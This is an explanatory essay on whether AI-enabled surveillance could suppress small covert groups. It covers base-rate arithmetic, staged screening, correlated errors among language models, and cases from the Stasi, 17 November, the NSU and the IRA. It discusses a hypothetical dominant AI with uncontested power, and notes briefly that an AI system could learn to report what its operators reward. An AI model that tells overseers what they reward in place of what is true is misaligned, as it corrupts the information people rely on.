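# Can AI-enabled surveillance suppress small covert groups? The historical cases and the arguments

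## The question and the arithmetic of finding rare people

A covert group is a set of one to several hundred people who act together and hide their membership or plans. Examples include terrorist cells, resistance networks and conspiracies against a government. Police forces and intelligence services have long searched for such groups by intercepting messages and recruiting informers, people in or near a group who secretly report on it. More recently, they have added software that sorts the records of whole populations. Progress in artificial intelligence has raised the question of how well software can find these groups, and whether it could make suppression reliable. Suppression means keeping a group from doing what it intends, whether or not the authorities find every member.

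Some people think an AI able to read every message and watch every street would stop any covert group before it acted. Earlier surveillance states collected far more than their officers could read, and software removes that limit. The argument is strongest for a dominant AI, meaning an AI system, or an institution run by AI systems, with uncontested military and economic power. Versions of it appear in the writing of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and of the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

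Sceptics answer that states with enormous advantages in money, manpower and legal power have repeatedly missed groups of a few people, sometimes when they already had the members' names on file. They add that in a population of hundreds of millions, even a very accurate test for members of such groups would flag mostly innocent people. This arithmetic is correct, but how much it proves is harder to say, and depends on what happens after the test flags someone and on whom it misses.

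### Four tasks

"Finding" a covert group can mean at least four things: identifying someone, for instance by tying an anonymous account to a name; inferring what that person intends; predicting when they will act; or locating them in time to intervene. Skill at one of these is weak evidence of skill at the others, and failure at any of them may mean failing to stop the attack.

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) is by Jeff Jonas, then an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper, then a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute. It illustrates the gap with the case of two of the 11 September 2001 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Covert surveillance placed both men at a planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, and in March the CIA learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Officials knew that both had links to al-Qaeda.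 On 24 August 2001 the two names went onto a State Department watchlist, and the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had thirty days to make some effort to find him. The attack came eighteen days after the watchlisting. Al-Hazmi, meanwhile, had a car registered in his own name and was listed under it in the San Diego telephone directory.

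The government had identified the men and had good reason to suspect their intentions. It did not know when they might act, and it did not find them, although Jonas and Harper think a private investigator with a commercial database could easily have done so.

Intention is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. According to the US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), purchases and training show what people are able to do, while judging what they want depends on whom they talk to and what they read. The committee found good scientific support for inferring simple emotions or arousal from behaviour and physiology, weak support for detecting deception, and none for detecting terrorist intent. That finding is old, and it applies more to cameras and body sensors than to a system that reads private messages. Even a correct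 judgement of intention does not show when people will act, so whoever is watching must either lock them up for what they might do or keep watching and risk being too late.

### Precision and the base rate

Jonas and Harper distinguish two ways of searching records. A subject-based search starts from a known suspect and follows that person's calls, payments and addresses to other people. A pattern-based search starts without a suspect and scans everyone's data for a suspicious pattern. Hopes for AI surveillance rest largely on pattern-based search, because a group that hides well gives investigators no suspect to start from.

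How well a pattern-based search works depends on the base rate *b*, the share of the whole population that belongs to the group; the detection rate *d*, the share of real members that the test flags; and the false-positive rate *f*, the share of everyone else that the test flags by mistake. Together they fix the precision, which is the share of flagged people who really belong to the group:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

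In a country of 300 million people with 3,000 plotters, the base rate is one in 100,000. A test that correctly flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 2,970 plotters and about 3 million other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters, would be 2,970 divided by roughly 3,003,000, or about one in a thousand (0.1%).

Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more than raising the detection rate. A test that caught every plotter would add 30 names to the list and leave the 3 million false positives on it. For half the flagged people to be plotters, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000, rather than one in 100. The smaller the group, the more false positives there are for each plotter. Jonas and Harper cite a version of this calculation by the law professor Jeffrey Rosen in which the only targets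 are the 19 hijackers of 2001. A 99% accurate test still flags some 3 million people, or about 160,000 for each hijacker.

### Too few plots to learn from

Jonas and Harper doubt that anyone could build a 99% accurate test in the first place. Companies use millions of past purchases to predict what customers will buy, and banks detect card fraud with models built on thousands of known frauds a year. Even so, most people ignore a well-aimed advertisement, and each ignored advertisement costs the sender perhaps a dollar. Major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years, each with its own plan and method, so they are too few and too varied for software to learn what preparation looks like.

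Jonas and Harper object to the fallback of searching for anything unusual, because everyone is unusual in some respect and plotters can try to behave as normally as possible. The National Research Council adds that the more characteristics a search considers at once (travel, purchases, calls, withdrawals), the more people turn out to have a rare combination of them, and nearly all of those people are innocent. Its committee expected minimal benefit from pattern-based search when investigators had neither past examples to train on nor a person or event to start from. When they had a person to start from, it thought subject-based search was certain to be very useful.

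Jonas and Harper also describe a search that Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, ran in the days after the 2001 attacks. He searched American records for people with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion, and listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Five of them were hijackers. That is a far higher concentration than the base rate of 19 in nearly 300 million, but it is still a precision of only 0.4%. The search also missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, even though Asher designed it when the attackers and their methods were already known.

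How much of this still applies to modern AI is debatable. The shortage of examples is a problem for software that looks for statistical patterns in past cases. A system that can read a conversation and follow what the speakers are planning may not need examples of past plots, just as a human detective doesn't. But the shortage still makes it hard to measure how well such a system works. The National Research Council's committee knew of no data set that contained both terrorists and ordinary people, correctly labelled, and without one nobody can check a claimed detection rate of 99%.

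### Filtering in stages

The best-known reply came a month later in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale's (2007) testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee as head of a technology-policy research centre. He accepted the arithmetic and worked a similar example. With the same 300 million people and 3,000 plotters, a test that is 99.9% accurate flags 2,997 plotters, misses three, and also flags about 300,000 innocent people. But he rejected the assumption that a real system would run one test, once, and then act against everyone it flagged.

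Taipale said that real systems work in stages. A simple first test runs on a population that already carries more than average risk. Only the people it flags go on to a second test, which uses more data and makes fewer errors. Investigators then follow links from confirmed members to people the earlier tests did not flag. On the shortage of examples, he answered that attacks may be rare, but identity theft, money transfers, weapons purchases and visits to training camps are less rare, and all leave patterns. He also thought the contrast between the two kinds of search was exaggerated, because they were ends of a spectrum and a working system would use both.

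The reply is strong with the numbers in the worked example. Suppose three tests each have a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, so an innocent person flagged by one test is no more likely than other innocent people to be flagged by the next. Only people flagged by all three tests remain under suspicion.

| Tests passed through | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
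|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,970 | about 3,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 2,940 | about 30,000 | 9% |
| Three | 2,911 | about 300 | 91% |

Precision rises from 0.1% to 91%, but each stage misses some real plotters. Three stages together miss 89, where a single test would have missed 30.

If the 3,000 plotters work in 600 groups of five, the 89 who slip through may matter less than they seem to. Each plotter has about a 3% chance of slipping through, and if the members' chances are independent, all five slip through about once in 43 million. Almost every group would have at least one flagged member, from whom a subject-based search could reach the rest. Taipale relied on research by the data-mining engineer Ted Senator, who returned to the subject in a 2009 workshop paper, *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*. The paper describes a design with two independent stages, 99% and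 99.9% accurate, that runs only on a high-risk 5% of the population whose members are ten times likelier to be plotters. Senator concludes that it would detect almost all groups of reasonable size. If "ten times likelier" means ten times the national average, that 5% contains 1,500 of the 3,000 plotters. The other half are excluded before the first test, so the design depends on links to find them.

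In *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, his answers to senators after the hearing, Harper (2007) attacked this dependence. He called the pre-selected population a form of cheating, because researchers cannot assume they know where the terrorists are and then claim success for finding them there. He made the same complaint about following links from "true positives", because nobody in a live search knows which positives are true. If investigators instead follow links from everyone under suspicion, suspicion soon spreads to almost everybody. He also thought that if following links does make the method succeed, link analysis is the part that works.

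Harper's point about links seems right, and Senator partly agrees. He wrote that pattern-based search was unlikely to be useful as the first step of mass screening, for the reasons Jonas and Harper gave, and that following connections from known risky people matters more. The complaint about true positives is weaker, because a second, more thorough investigation can confirm some suspects, and their links are more useful than those of people who were only flagged.

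Much of this debate draws on a modest simulation in *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003). It had 1,000 clusters of five people, and 2% of the clusters were made up of plotters. Each person had four links, half of them inside the cluster. A first test gave everyone a noisy score. A second pass then averaged each person's score with the scores of the people they were linked to. An innocent person with a high score by chance usually had innocent neighbours, whose scores pulled the average down, and the second ranking beat the first at every threshold. In a variant that gathered links only around the top-scoring 2%, the system still did moderately well while opening the full records of about 10% of people. But the simulated base rate was 2,000 times that of the worked example. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau offered the model as an illustration and did not claim that a real system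 would work.

### When the tests err on the same people

The table's results depend on the three tests making independent errors. If they all wrongly flag the same people, the second and third tests leave all 3 million innocent people on the list. Even a small overlap sharply reduces precision. For example, tests of travel, payments and purchases would all flag a chemistry student who often visits family in a war zone and sends them cash, though the student has an innocent reason for each activity. If just 1% of the first test's false positives are people like this, whom every later test also flags, about 30,300 innocent people remain after all three stages instead of 300, and precision falls from 91% to about 9%.

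Jensen and colleagues criticised a computing association for multiplying one month's false positives to get a yearly total, arguing that monthly screenings would largely flag the same people again. They also warned that a first test may make the same error on several members of one cluster, because people who are close to each other resemble each other. A family or a club can then look like a cell, and averaging its members' scores, which was meant to clear them, reinforces the mistake.

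The same resemblance can hide real groups. If the five members of a group share whatever causes the tests to miss a plotter, the tests will miss all five or none of them. The 89 missed plotters would then make up about 18 complete groups, with no flagged member to lead investigators to the others.

Recent evidence suggests that stacked AI systems would not err independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average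 correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro's models are now old, but the pattern persists in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

In the experiment closest to screening people, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions, and the models' errors were again highly correlated. None of the experiments looked for plotters, and résumés and exam questions are only rough proxies for surveillance records. Three tests that draw on different kinds of data should share fewer errors than three models reading the same file. But a designer who wants the 91% has to show that the tests' errors are independent, and the natural design, in which one capable model checks another's work, is a poor way to achieve that.

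### What cheap follow-up changes

Jonas and Harper thought investigating 3 million people was impractical on budget grounds alone. In 2006 that was hard to dispute, since at ten hours per person the work would occupy about 15,000 investigators for a year. An AI system that could read a person's messages and records for a few dollars would make this an ordinary government expense and greatly weaken the false-positive argument. But the government would still be inspecting the private lives of 3 million innocent people, and any errors that survived the follow-up could lead to wrongful arrests.

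Cheaper follow-up investigations do not find the plotters whom the first test missed. In the worked example, 30 plotters are missing from the list of 3 million people, so machines will not find them however thoroughly they examine everyone on it. If machines make investigations cheap enough, a watcher can loosen the first test so that it flags more people and misses fewer plotters. At the limit, the watcher drops the first test and investigates the whole population in depth. The number of plotters missed then depends on what the deepest investigation can detect, which is limited by what people's records contain, and reading those records more cheaply does not add information to them.

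As the National Research Council notes, a security service can estimate its false-positive rate by investigating a sample of the people it flags. Measuring how many plotters it misses is much harder, because the service would have to know about plotters among the people it cleared.

In *Can Total Information Awareness work*, an early defence of mass screening, the data-mining specialist Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002) argued that suspicious patterns stand out from the noise given enough history and repetition. This argument is stronger for groups that communicate, buy things and meet over months, and much weaker for someone who acts alone and once. Jensen and colleagues conceded that their method offers almost no advantage against plotters who do not interact with one another, and Senator called the problem of the lone attacker the most serious objection he reviewed. Against lone attackers,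 he relied mainly on measures other than search, such as tighter control of dangerous materials and efforts to reduce people's motives for violence.

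## East Germany's Stasi and mass informing

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was the secret police of communist East Germany from 1950 to 1989. It worked for the ruling party, the SED, and relied mainly on people and paper records to watch the population. In practice, the law hardly restrained it. Germany opened the Stasi's files after it collapsed, so historians can compare what its officers knew with what people were doing.

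### Staff, informers and card files

In 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the BStU, the agency that managed the Stasi's files after it was dissolved. East Germany had about 16.4 million inhabitants, so there was about one employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 87.

Historians disagree about the second figure. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in 2013 that only about 109,000 of these people were informers in any ordinary sense. Münkel (2015), in *Staatssicherheit*, breaks the informers down by task. More than 33,000 were citizens well known for their pro-government views, so people with something to hide seldom confided in them. About 30,000 entries were for people who lent the Stasi a flat, a telephone or a letterbox for secret meetings. Some 90,000 kept an eye on their own workplace or field. Fewer than 4,000, or roughly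 one for every 4,000 inhabitants, were assigned to infiltrate groups that the Stasi considered hostile. This last number matters most for the suppression of covert groups, and it is about 2% of the headline figure.

The Stasi also opened letters. Its post department selected them by outward features, handwriting or address, steamed them open, copied whatever looked relevant and tried to return them to the mail within twelve hours. The checks for features and handwriting ran all the time and were a pattern-based search done by hand, while the address checks were subject-based.

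Almost all of the Stasi's telephone tapping inside East Germany targeted specific people or numbers, which other departments supplied. About 1,000 people worked on this tapping in 1989. A separate department, with over 2,300 staff at headquarters and 600 more in the regions, monitored calls across the border and West German radio traffic.

The officers recorded what they learned on index cards. According to the Stasi Records Archive's *And this was a reason for imprisonment*, the regional office in Karl-Marx-Stadt (now Chemnitz) left behind nearly 2.3 million cards and about seven kilometres of records. The district had fewer than two million residents.

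### Infiltration and Zersetzung

In the 1950s and 1960s, when Stasi officers thought they had confirmed a suspicion, the case usually ended in arrest and trial. By the 1970s, East Germany wanted international recognition and political trials had become an embarrassment, so the Stasi turned to *Zersetzung*, roughly "corrosion". Officers studied an opposition group closely to split it or make it harmless while hiding the state's role. Informers sowed distrust between members, arranged failures in their lives and damaged their reputations. Münkel reports that by the 1980s, prosecution of the political opposition was increasingly the exception.

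Informers worked well against groups the Stasi already knew about. Ibrahim Böhme and the lawyer Wolfgang Schnur, for example, spent years in opposition circles, reporting on them and trying to paralyse their work. Both men were so well placed that they led new political parties in the winter of 1989–90, until their Stasi files revealed that they had been informers.

The Stasi could also penetrate groups that took secrecy more seriously. The KPD/ML, a small West German communist party hostile to the East German government, built an illegal section in East Germany. A Stasi report in the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, describes six Berlin cells of three to six people each, with links into six other districts, and gives the cover names of two leaders. According to the report, officers knew from secret sources that the group had spent party money on cars and photographic equipment,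 but they could not prove where the money came from.

Wunschik (1996) says in *Die Hauptabteilung XXII*, a study of the Stasi's counter-terrorism department, that the department fought this group without compromise and at great expense. It had the resources to do so. In 1988 it had 248 staff and 243 informers for about 30 cases, or roughly eight of each per case. Stasi headquarters as a whole ran only about 300 such cases at a time. The Stasi could watch hundreds of suspects or groups this closely, but it had to choose them first.

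It is hard to say how much violence all this prevented. MfS, an internal review of 1978–79 titled with the ministry's initials, lists 13 people whose "terror crimes" the Stasi uncovered in time, seven during planning and six just before they acted. The category was broad and included attempts to force a way across the border. Wunschik considers organised militant resistance unthinkable in such a repressive state, and thinks the Stasi mostly imagined the danger of imported terrorism. If so, surveillance was only one reason there were almost no armed groups, along with closed borders, harsh sentences and the lack of a radical scene like the West's. The Stasi rarely had to find a determined armed group, so its record is weak evidence of how often it would have succeeded.

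Some individuals and pairs did evade Stasi detection. Wunschik counts 14 attempts to hijack aircraft between 1962 and 1973, nearly all by people trying to flee. Four succeeded. The other ten failed only after they had begun, when someone overpowered the hijackers or a pilot tricked them by landing inside East Germany.

### The tank monument in Karl-Marx-Stadt

On the evening of 9 March 1980, a local man named Josef Kneifel set off a bomb at a Soviet tank in Karl-Marx-Stadt that served as a monument to the Red Army's victory over Nazi Germany. Western media reported the attack as a protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

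Schmidt (1994), a former Stasi lieutenant colonel who wanted to stop Kneifel from becoming a hero, writes that the explosion happened shortly before ten o'clock, when Kneifel expected everyone to be indoors watching a crime drama on Western television. He adds that a piece of the tank's track landed near a police station. Schmidt was hostile to Kneifel, but the details fit a man who planned alone and had thought about who might see him.

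The investigation was large. The Stasi opened a formal case named "Panzer" (tank), and its file has at least six parts. The catalogue entry for the Bundesarchiv's *Ermittlungen zum Sprengstoffanschlag auf das Denkmal eines sowjetischen Panzers* (1980) mentions an offender profile. Other Bundesarchiv files cover lapses at local factories where someone might have made explosives, and checks on people around the hostage-takers in another incident in the city. Officers started from the bomb and from people already under suspicion, as any police force would.

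Meanwhile Kneifel was still free. MfS (1980), the ministry's internal report on the case, says that he sent anonymous letters threatening attacks on local party and state officials during a youth festival at Whitsun, eleven weeks after the bombing. By the time of the report, later that year, he was in custody, and officers had found homemade weapons, ammunition and explosives in his possession. The report credits cooperation between departments but does not say what clue led to him, or whether the letters, which gave the Stasi's post inspectors evidence to examine, contributed to the arrest.

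The Stasi arrested four of Kneifel's acquaintances who had known about the bombing and had helped him in various ways. So five people had shared a secret that a whole regional office was trying to uncover.

The informer numbers make this less surprising. If one inhabitant in 87 was an informer and the Stasi had spread them evenly, a group of five would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one. The chance would have reached one half only in a group of 60. For Kneifel's circle even 6% is probably too high, because about half of all informers belonged to the SED and a man who hated the party was unlikely to confide in its members. Mass informing catches people who talk widely, but to get inside a group of five, the Stasi had to send in an informer or recruit a member, and it first had to know that the group existed.

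The same MfS report describes a similar case. On 20 October 1979, a homemade bomb exploded at the onion market in Weimar and injured a child. More than seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a second device with a timer turned up at the town's railway station. The Stasi eventually arrested seven members of a loose group of teenagers and young adults. Some said they had wanted to avenge friends from the group whom the state had already jailed. The Stasi had therefore known of this circle before the second bomb but failed to stop it.

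Non-violent activity could also go on for a long time. According to the Stasi Records Archive, two friends spread more than 400 leaflets in Karl-Marx-Stadt between October 1980 and November 1981, after the tank bombing there had put the Stasi on alert.

### Reading the material and believing it

The Stasi collected more than it could use. A Stasi diploma thesis claimed that in the 1970s a single reader got through about 800 letters a day, or one every 36 seconds in an eight-hour shift. Münkel finds it hard to believe that anyone could keep up this pace while applying an ever longer list of criteria. In the 1980s the Leipzig office had machines that could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift, but too few people to run them and read the letters. The Stasi was also technically able to listen to 4,000 domestic calls at once, but had far too few staff to analyse them.

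Language models could now do this reading and listening cheaply. They would have helped the Stasi against people who discussed their plans by post or telephone, but less against five people who talked face to face, unless the Stasi had also bugged their homes. It did bug homes, but much less often than it tapped telephones, because installing the microphones was laborious.

Reading the reports better would not have made the sources more truthful. People who feared punishment hid their opinions in public, which is why the Stasi wanted informers at pub tables and family parties. Most informers had mixed motives, including conviction, hope of advantage, a taste for adventure and fear of refusing. The Stasi avoided blackmail because blackmailed informers proved unreliable. It preferred believers, who were more dependable but heard less from critics of the regime. It dropped some informers as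 unproductive, and in the 1980s many got out by confessing to friends or pastors that they were informers, which made them useless as spies. The Stasi also distrusted people who came forward to denounce a neighbour, since their motives were unclear and their stories did not always hold up.

The Stasi still sometimes believed invented stories. Neumann describes one case in *Die Staatssicherheit weiß alles, kann alles und macht keine Fehler*. A man fled to East Germany to escape a West German prison sentence. When the East German authorities wanted to send him back, he claimed to be a West German spy and told his interrogators elaborate stories about a network of agents that did not exist. The Stasi arrested twelve people in the district of Suhl and interrogated them repeatedly over several years, and they were convicted. Years of investigation did not correct these false positives, because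 the investigators were looking for confirmation and had the power to extract it.

The officers also had an interest in finding enemies. Wunschik suggests that the counter-terrorism department stretched its definition of a terrorist group partly to justify its own existence. An AI system would not be motivated by budgets or promotions, but it could still learn to report what its operators reward, and it would still depend on information from frightened or self-interested people.

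### What the Stasi knew in 1989

East Germany's collapse in 1989 is weaker evidence about covert groups than it looks, though it is usually cited as proof that total surveillance fails.

The Stasi knew the organised opposition well. In a report of 1 June 1989, it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members and identified a hard core of about 60 people. In Leipzig, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, a few hundred activists belonged to nearly two dozen groups, mostly under the limited protection of the Protestant church, and the Stasi kept monthly lists of leaflets and other written protest.

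These groups brought down the state with the help of huge numbers of people who belonged to no group, not by carrying out a secret plan. A few months earlier, those people had probably not known that they would march. On 31 August Erich Mielke, the minister, asked senior officers whether a new 17 June was about to break out, meaning the 1953 uprising that the Stasi had failed to see coming. One assured him that it was not. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Reading every letter in the country might have revealed how unhappy people were, but the Stasi already had plenty of reports on that. The letters could not easily have revealed how many people would march once they saw others marching, because that depended on events that had not yet happened.

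The second failure was a lack of will. Armed police and soldiers stood ready in Leipzig on 9 October, but their commanders let the march pass. The party leadership was divided, and the Soviet Union was not going to rescue it. Horsch (1997), in *Hat nicht wenigstens die Stasi die Stimmung im Lande gekannt?*, describes the Stasi chief in the Karl-Marx-Stadt district as ready to use harsher methods but waiting in vain for direction from the party. Münkel sees this as an old weakness, since the Stasi had never been able to change course without concrete instructions. On 15 January 1990, demonstrators occupied the Stasi's headquarters.

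If soldiers had opened fire in Leipzig, the protests might well have ended there, as they had in Beijing four months earlier, and the Stasi's failure to predict the crowds would have mattered much less. A dominant AI would not need the consent of reluctant commanders and could use force where East Germany did not, so 1989 gives little reason to expect that open protest would bring such a system down. Kneifel's case is different because the Stasi was willing to arrest him but for months did not know whom to arrest.

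### The cost to everyone else

In *The Legacy of Surveillance* (2010), the economists Marcus Jacob and Marcel Tyrell compared East German counties by the number of informers per inhabitant to estimate how surveillance affected the people who lived under it. An informer density one standard deviation higher was associated with election turnout about 0.6 percentage points lower and about 10% less involvement in clubs and associations. By their rough estimate, surveillance accounted for about 7% of the gap in income per head between East and West Germany and about a quarter of the gap in unemployment.

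*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already troubled or distrustful. Each district's Stasi office had its own recruitment habits, so informer density could differ sharply between otherwise similar counties. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and public institutions less, earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves.

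This design is much more convincing than a simple comparison of counties, though it cannot show which part of the system did the damage. Some people lost their careers because of informers' reports, and many others learned to keep quiet around colleagues and friends. Software that reads messages would not require anyone to betray a friend, so it might do less harm to trust between people, though they could still learn to keep quiet.

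## Three armed groups in Europe: 17 November, the National Socialist Underground and the Provisional IRA

Greece, reunified Germany and the United Kingdom each spent years searching for members of armed groups who went on killing, whereas the Stasi had almost no armed groups to find in East Germany. In Greece, 17 November was a tiny closed group that nobody is known to have infiltrated. In Germany, the three fugitives who called themselves the National Socialist Underground had friends who were reporting to the authorities. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland was far larger and kept recruiting, so British officers could get informers inside it, including one in the unit that hunted informers.

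### 17 November

17 November was a Marxist-Leninist group named after the date in 1973 when Greece's military dictatorship crushed a student uprising. Its first victim was Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, whom gunmen shot outside his home on 23 December 1975. Over the next 26 years the police arrested none of its members, while the group carried out 103 known shootings, bombings and robberies and killed 23 people, including diplomats, businessmen and a member of parliament.

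The police had plenty of evidence about 17 November's attacks. The gunmen reused the same .45 pistols, so ballistics tests tied the killings together, and the group sent out long statements explaining them. This evidence showed that one organisation was at work, but it did not identify any of the members. The American and Greek governments offered millions of dollars for information. British detectives joined the search after the group killed Stephen Saunders, the British military attaché, in June 2000.

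On 29 June 2002 a bomb went off in the hands of Savvas Xiros, an icon painter and member of 17 November, in the port of Piraeus. He was carrying a revolver that the group had taken from a policeman it killed in a 1984 bank robbery. His belongings, and what he told investigators from his hospital bed, led them to two safe houses and to other members, including two of his brothers. On 17 July police arrested the leader, Alexandros Giotopoulos, who had been living under a false name. A court convicted 15 people the following year. The group probably never had many more than 20 members.

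The police took over 26 years to find the first member and another 18 days to get from him to the leader. After the explosion they ran a subject-based search, following one man's relatives, keys and contacts. Family ties had probably helped keep the members loyal, but now made them easier to trace.

It is uncertain how far this case applies to more capable surveillance. Greek counter-terrorism was weak for much of the period, and some American officials suspected that politicians were protecting the group, though prosecutors never charged any politician with this. A better police force might have found Xiros earlier, but it would still have needed evidence that pointed to him, and the group seems to have left very little evidence of its members' identities in 26 years.

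### The National Socialist Underground

The German authorities knew the names of the National Socialist Underground's three core members before the group's first murder. On 26 January 1998 police searched garages in the eastern city of Jena and found pipe bombs and about 1.4 kilograms of TNT. Uwe Böhnhardt, a young neo-Nazi, was there when the search began, but the officers had no arrest warrant, so he was able to drive away. He disappeared with two friends, Uwe Mundlos and Beate Zschäpe, and the three lived under false identities in Chemnitz and later in nearby Zwickau.

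Between 2000 and 2007 the National Socialist Underground murdered ten people. Eight had Turkish roots, one was Greek and the last was a German policewoman. The group also carried out three bombings and financed itself with 15 robberies. Investigators later identified 100 to 150 associates who had helped its three members with things like money, papers and weapons, although most may not have known about the killings.

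On 4 November 2011 Mundlos and Böhnhardt robbed a bank in Eisenach and left on bicycles. A witness had seen two men loading bicycles into a camper van, and the police found the van. As officers approached, Mundlos apparently shot Böhnhardt and then himself. Zschäpe set fire to the flat in Zwickau, posted copies of a film in which the group claimed the murders, and gave herself up four days later. Until then, the police had not known that the group existed.

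German police ran two searches and never connected them. One was for three fugitives wanted over the Jena explosives, and it ended in 2003 when the time limit for prosecution ran out. The other, named "Bosporus", was for whoever was shooting shopkeepers. Ballistics tests had shown that the same Česká pistol killed all nine immigrants, but detectives assumed a link to organised crime and spent years investigating the victims' families and friends.

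In August 2013 a committee of inquiry of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, described how close the murder investigation had come to the right idea. In 2006 police profilers suggested that the killer might be someone who hated Turks. Bavarian detectives asked the state's domestic intelligence office for the names of right-wing extremists and, after months of delay, received 682, all from the Nuremberg area. The trio lived in Saxony, so they were not on the list.

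A system that could read every German police file might well have connected the search for three missing neo-Nazis with a history of bomb-making to the search for whoever was behind a series of murders and bombings aimed at immigrants. The link would not have proved anything, and other violent neo-Nazis would have matched too, but the detectives would have had a far shorter list to work through. Of the three cases, this is probably the clearest one in which better analysis of information the state already held could have saved lives.

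### Informers around the trio

Germany has a federal domestic intelligence office and one in each state, and in the 1990s many of them paid informers in the neo-Nazi scene. Tino Brandt led the Thuringian network the trio had belonged to, and Thuringia's office paid him about 200,000 marks between 1994 and 2001. After the three disappeared, he stayed in touch with people helping them. A commission under the former judge Gerhard Schäfer reported in 2012 that Brandt's handlers had supplied 2,000 marks for false passports, hoping to learn the names the three were using, but the handlers did not find the fugitives.

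Carsten Szczepanski, an informer for the state of Brandenburg, came closer in the late summer of 1998, two years before the first murder. He reported that Jan Werner, a man in Chemnitz, was trying to get weapons for the three, who were planning a robbery. Brandenburg's office told its counterparts in Thuringia and Saxony but would not let the police use the report, because that might have exposed Szczepanski. Police were already tapping Werner's phone and recorded a message in which he seems to have asked Szczepanski about the weapons, but nobody followed it up.

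Another informer, Thomas Starke, had supplied the trio with explosives before they went into hiding. In 2002 he told his handlers in the Berlin police that Werner was in contact with three people wanted in Thuringia. The handlers did not pass this on to the officers looking for the trio.

The Bundestag committee found no evidence that any authority had known about the murders or helped with them. It blamed a failure to share and evaluate information, and investigators' reluctance to consider a racist motive. In 2014 the Thuringian parliament's committee went further, saying the search had gone so badly that it was reasonable to suspect deliberate sabotage. Both explanations are hard to test now, partly because an official in the federal office shredded files on informers a week after the trio was exposed. The office's president, Heinz Fromm, resigned in 2012.

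So the informers did produce early leads. Software could have compared the reports, but Brandenburg deliberately withheld Szczepanski's, and an AI system that followed the same rule about protecting sources would have withheld it too. It is also unclear whether any informer knew about the murders. Friends of the people who hid the trio could hear about weapons and robberies, but the three may have told almost nobody about the rest.

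### The Provisional IRA and its cells

The Provisional IRA broke away from the older Irish Republican Army in December 1969 and fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Boutcher (2024) gives two counts of the people it killed, 1,705 and 1,781, in *Operation Kenova*, the interim report of a police inquiry he led into an informer inside the group. Both counts are higher than the number killed by any other organisation in the conflict. Between 275 and 300 of the IRA's own members also died.

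In its early years the IRA was organised like an army, with companies, battalions and brigades, and many of its members were well known in their neighbourhoods. On 9 August 1971 the government began to lock them up without trial, a form of preventive detention called internment, and it held 342 people within a day. Boutcher reports that 34 people died in the conflict in the seven months before internment and 140 more died by the end of the year. Violence was already rising, so internment does not explain the whole increase, but he thinks it united opposition to the government and helped the IRA to recruit.

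Arrests and interrogations still hurt the organisation badly. When Irish police caught the IRA's chief of staff, Seamus Twomey, in Dublin in December 1977, they found an internal report stating that interrogations lasting up to seven days were breaking volunteers. It recommended replacing the old units with small cells, so that a volunteer who talked could betray only a few people. The change also made the IRA smaller, with probably a few hundred people active at any one time. It accompanied a new strategy, the "Long War", which assumed the campaign would last many years.

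IRA cells relied on others for weapons and money, and the leadership wanted to know why operations failed. It had created the Internal Security Unit to protect the IRA from informers. The unit vetted recruits, investigated failed or compromised operations, and interrogated and killed people it suspected of informing. Because this work taught its members about operations in many cells, an informer inside the unit could learn far more than one in an ordinary cell.

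### Stakeknife

The British army recruited such a man in the late 1970s and code-named him Stakeknife. Most accounts identify him as Freddie Scappaticci, a Belfast bricklayer who denied it and died in 2023. The British government has refused to let investigators confirm or deny his identity. In the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *Operation Kenova* (2026), MPs urged the government to name him.

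Operation Kenova's *Kenova Final Report* (2025) describes an unusually productive source. The army's Force Research Unit, which ran informers, set up a separate office for him, called the "Rat Hole", and a telephone line he could call at any hour. His handlers met him roughly once a week for about a decade. Investigators recovered 3,517 reports based on what he said. Some contained only a sighting in the street or a bit of pub conversation, but many were long and valuable.

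Problems arose when handlers passed the information to Special Branch, the intelligence arm of the Northern Irish police, often with markings that forbade further distribution or any action without the army's permission. Special Branch officers later told Operation Kenova that these markings had restricted what they could do, while army officers generally insisted that acting on the intelligence was the police's responsibility. In the late 1980s the army stopped sharing Stakeknife's reports for several months because it believed Special Branch had used one without permission to identify a suspect in a policeman's murder.

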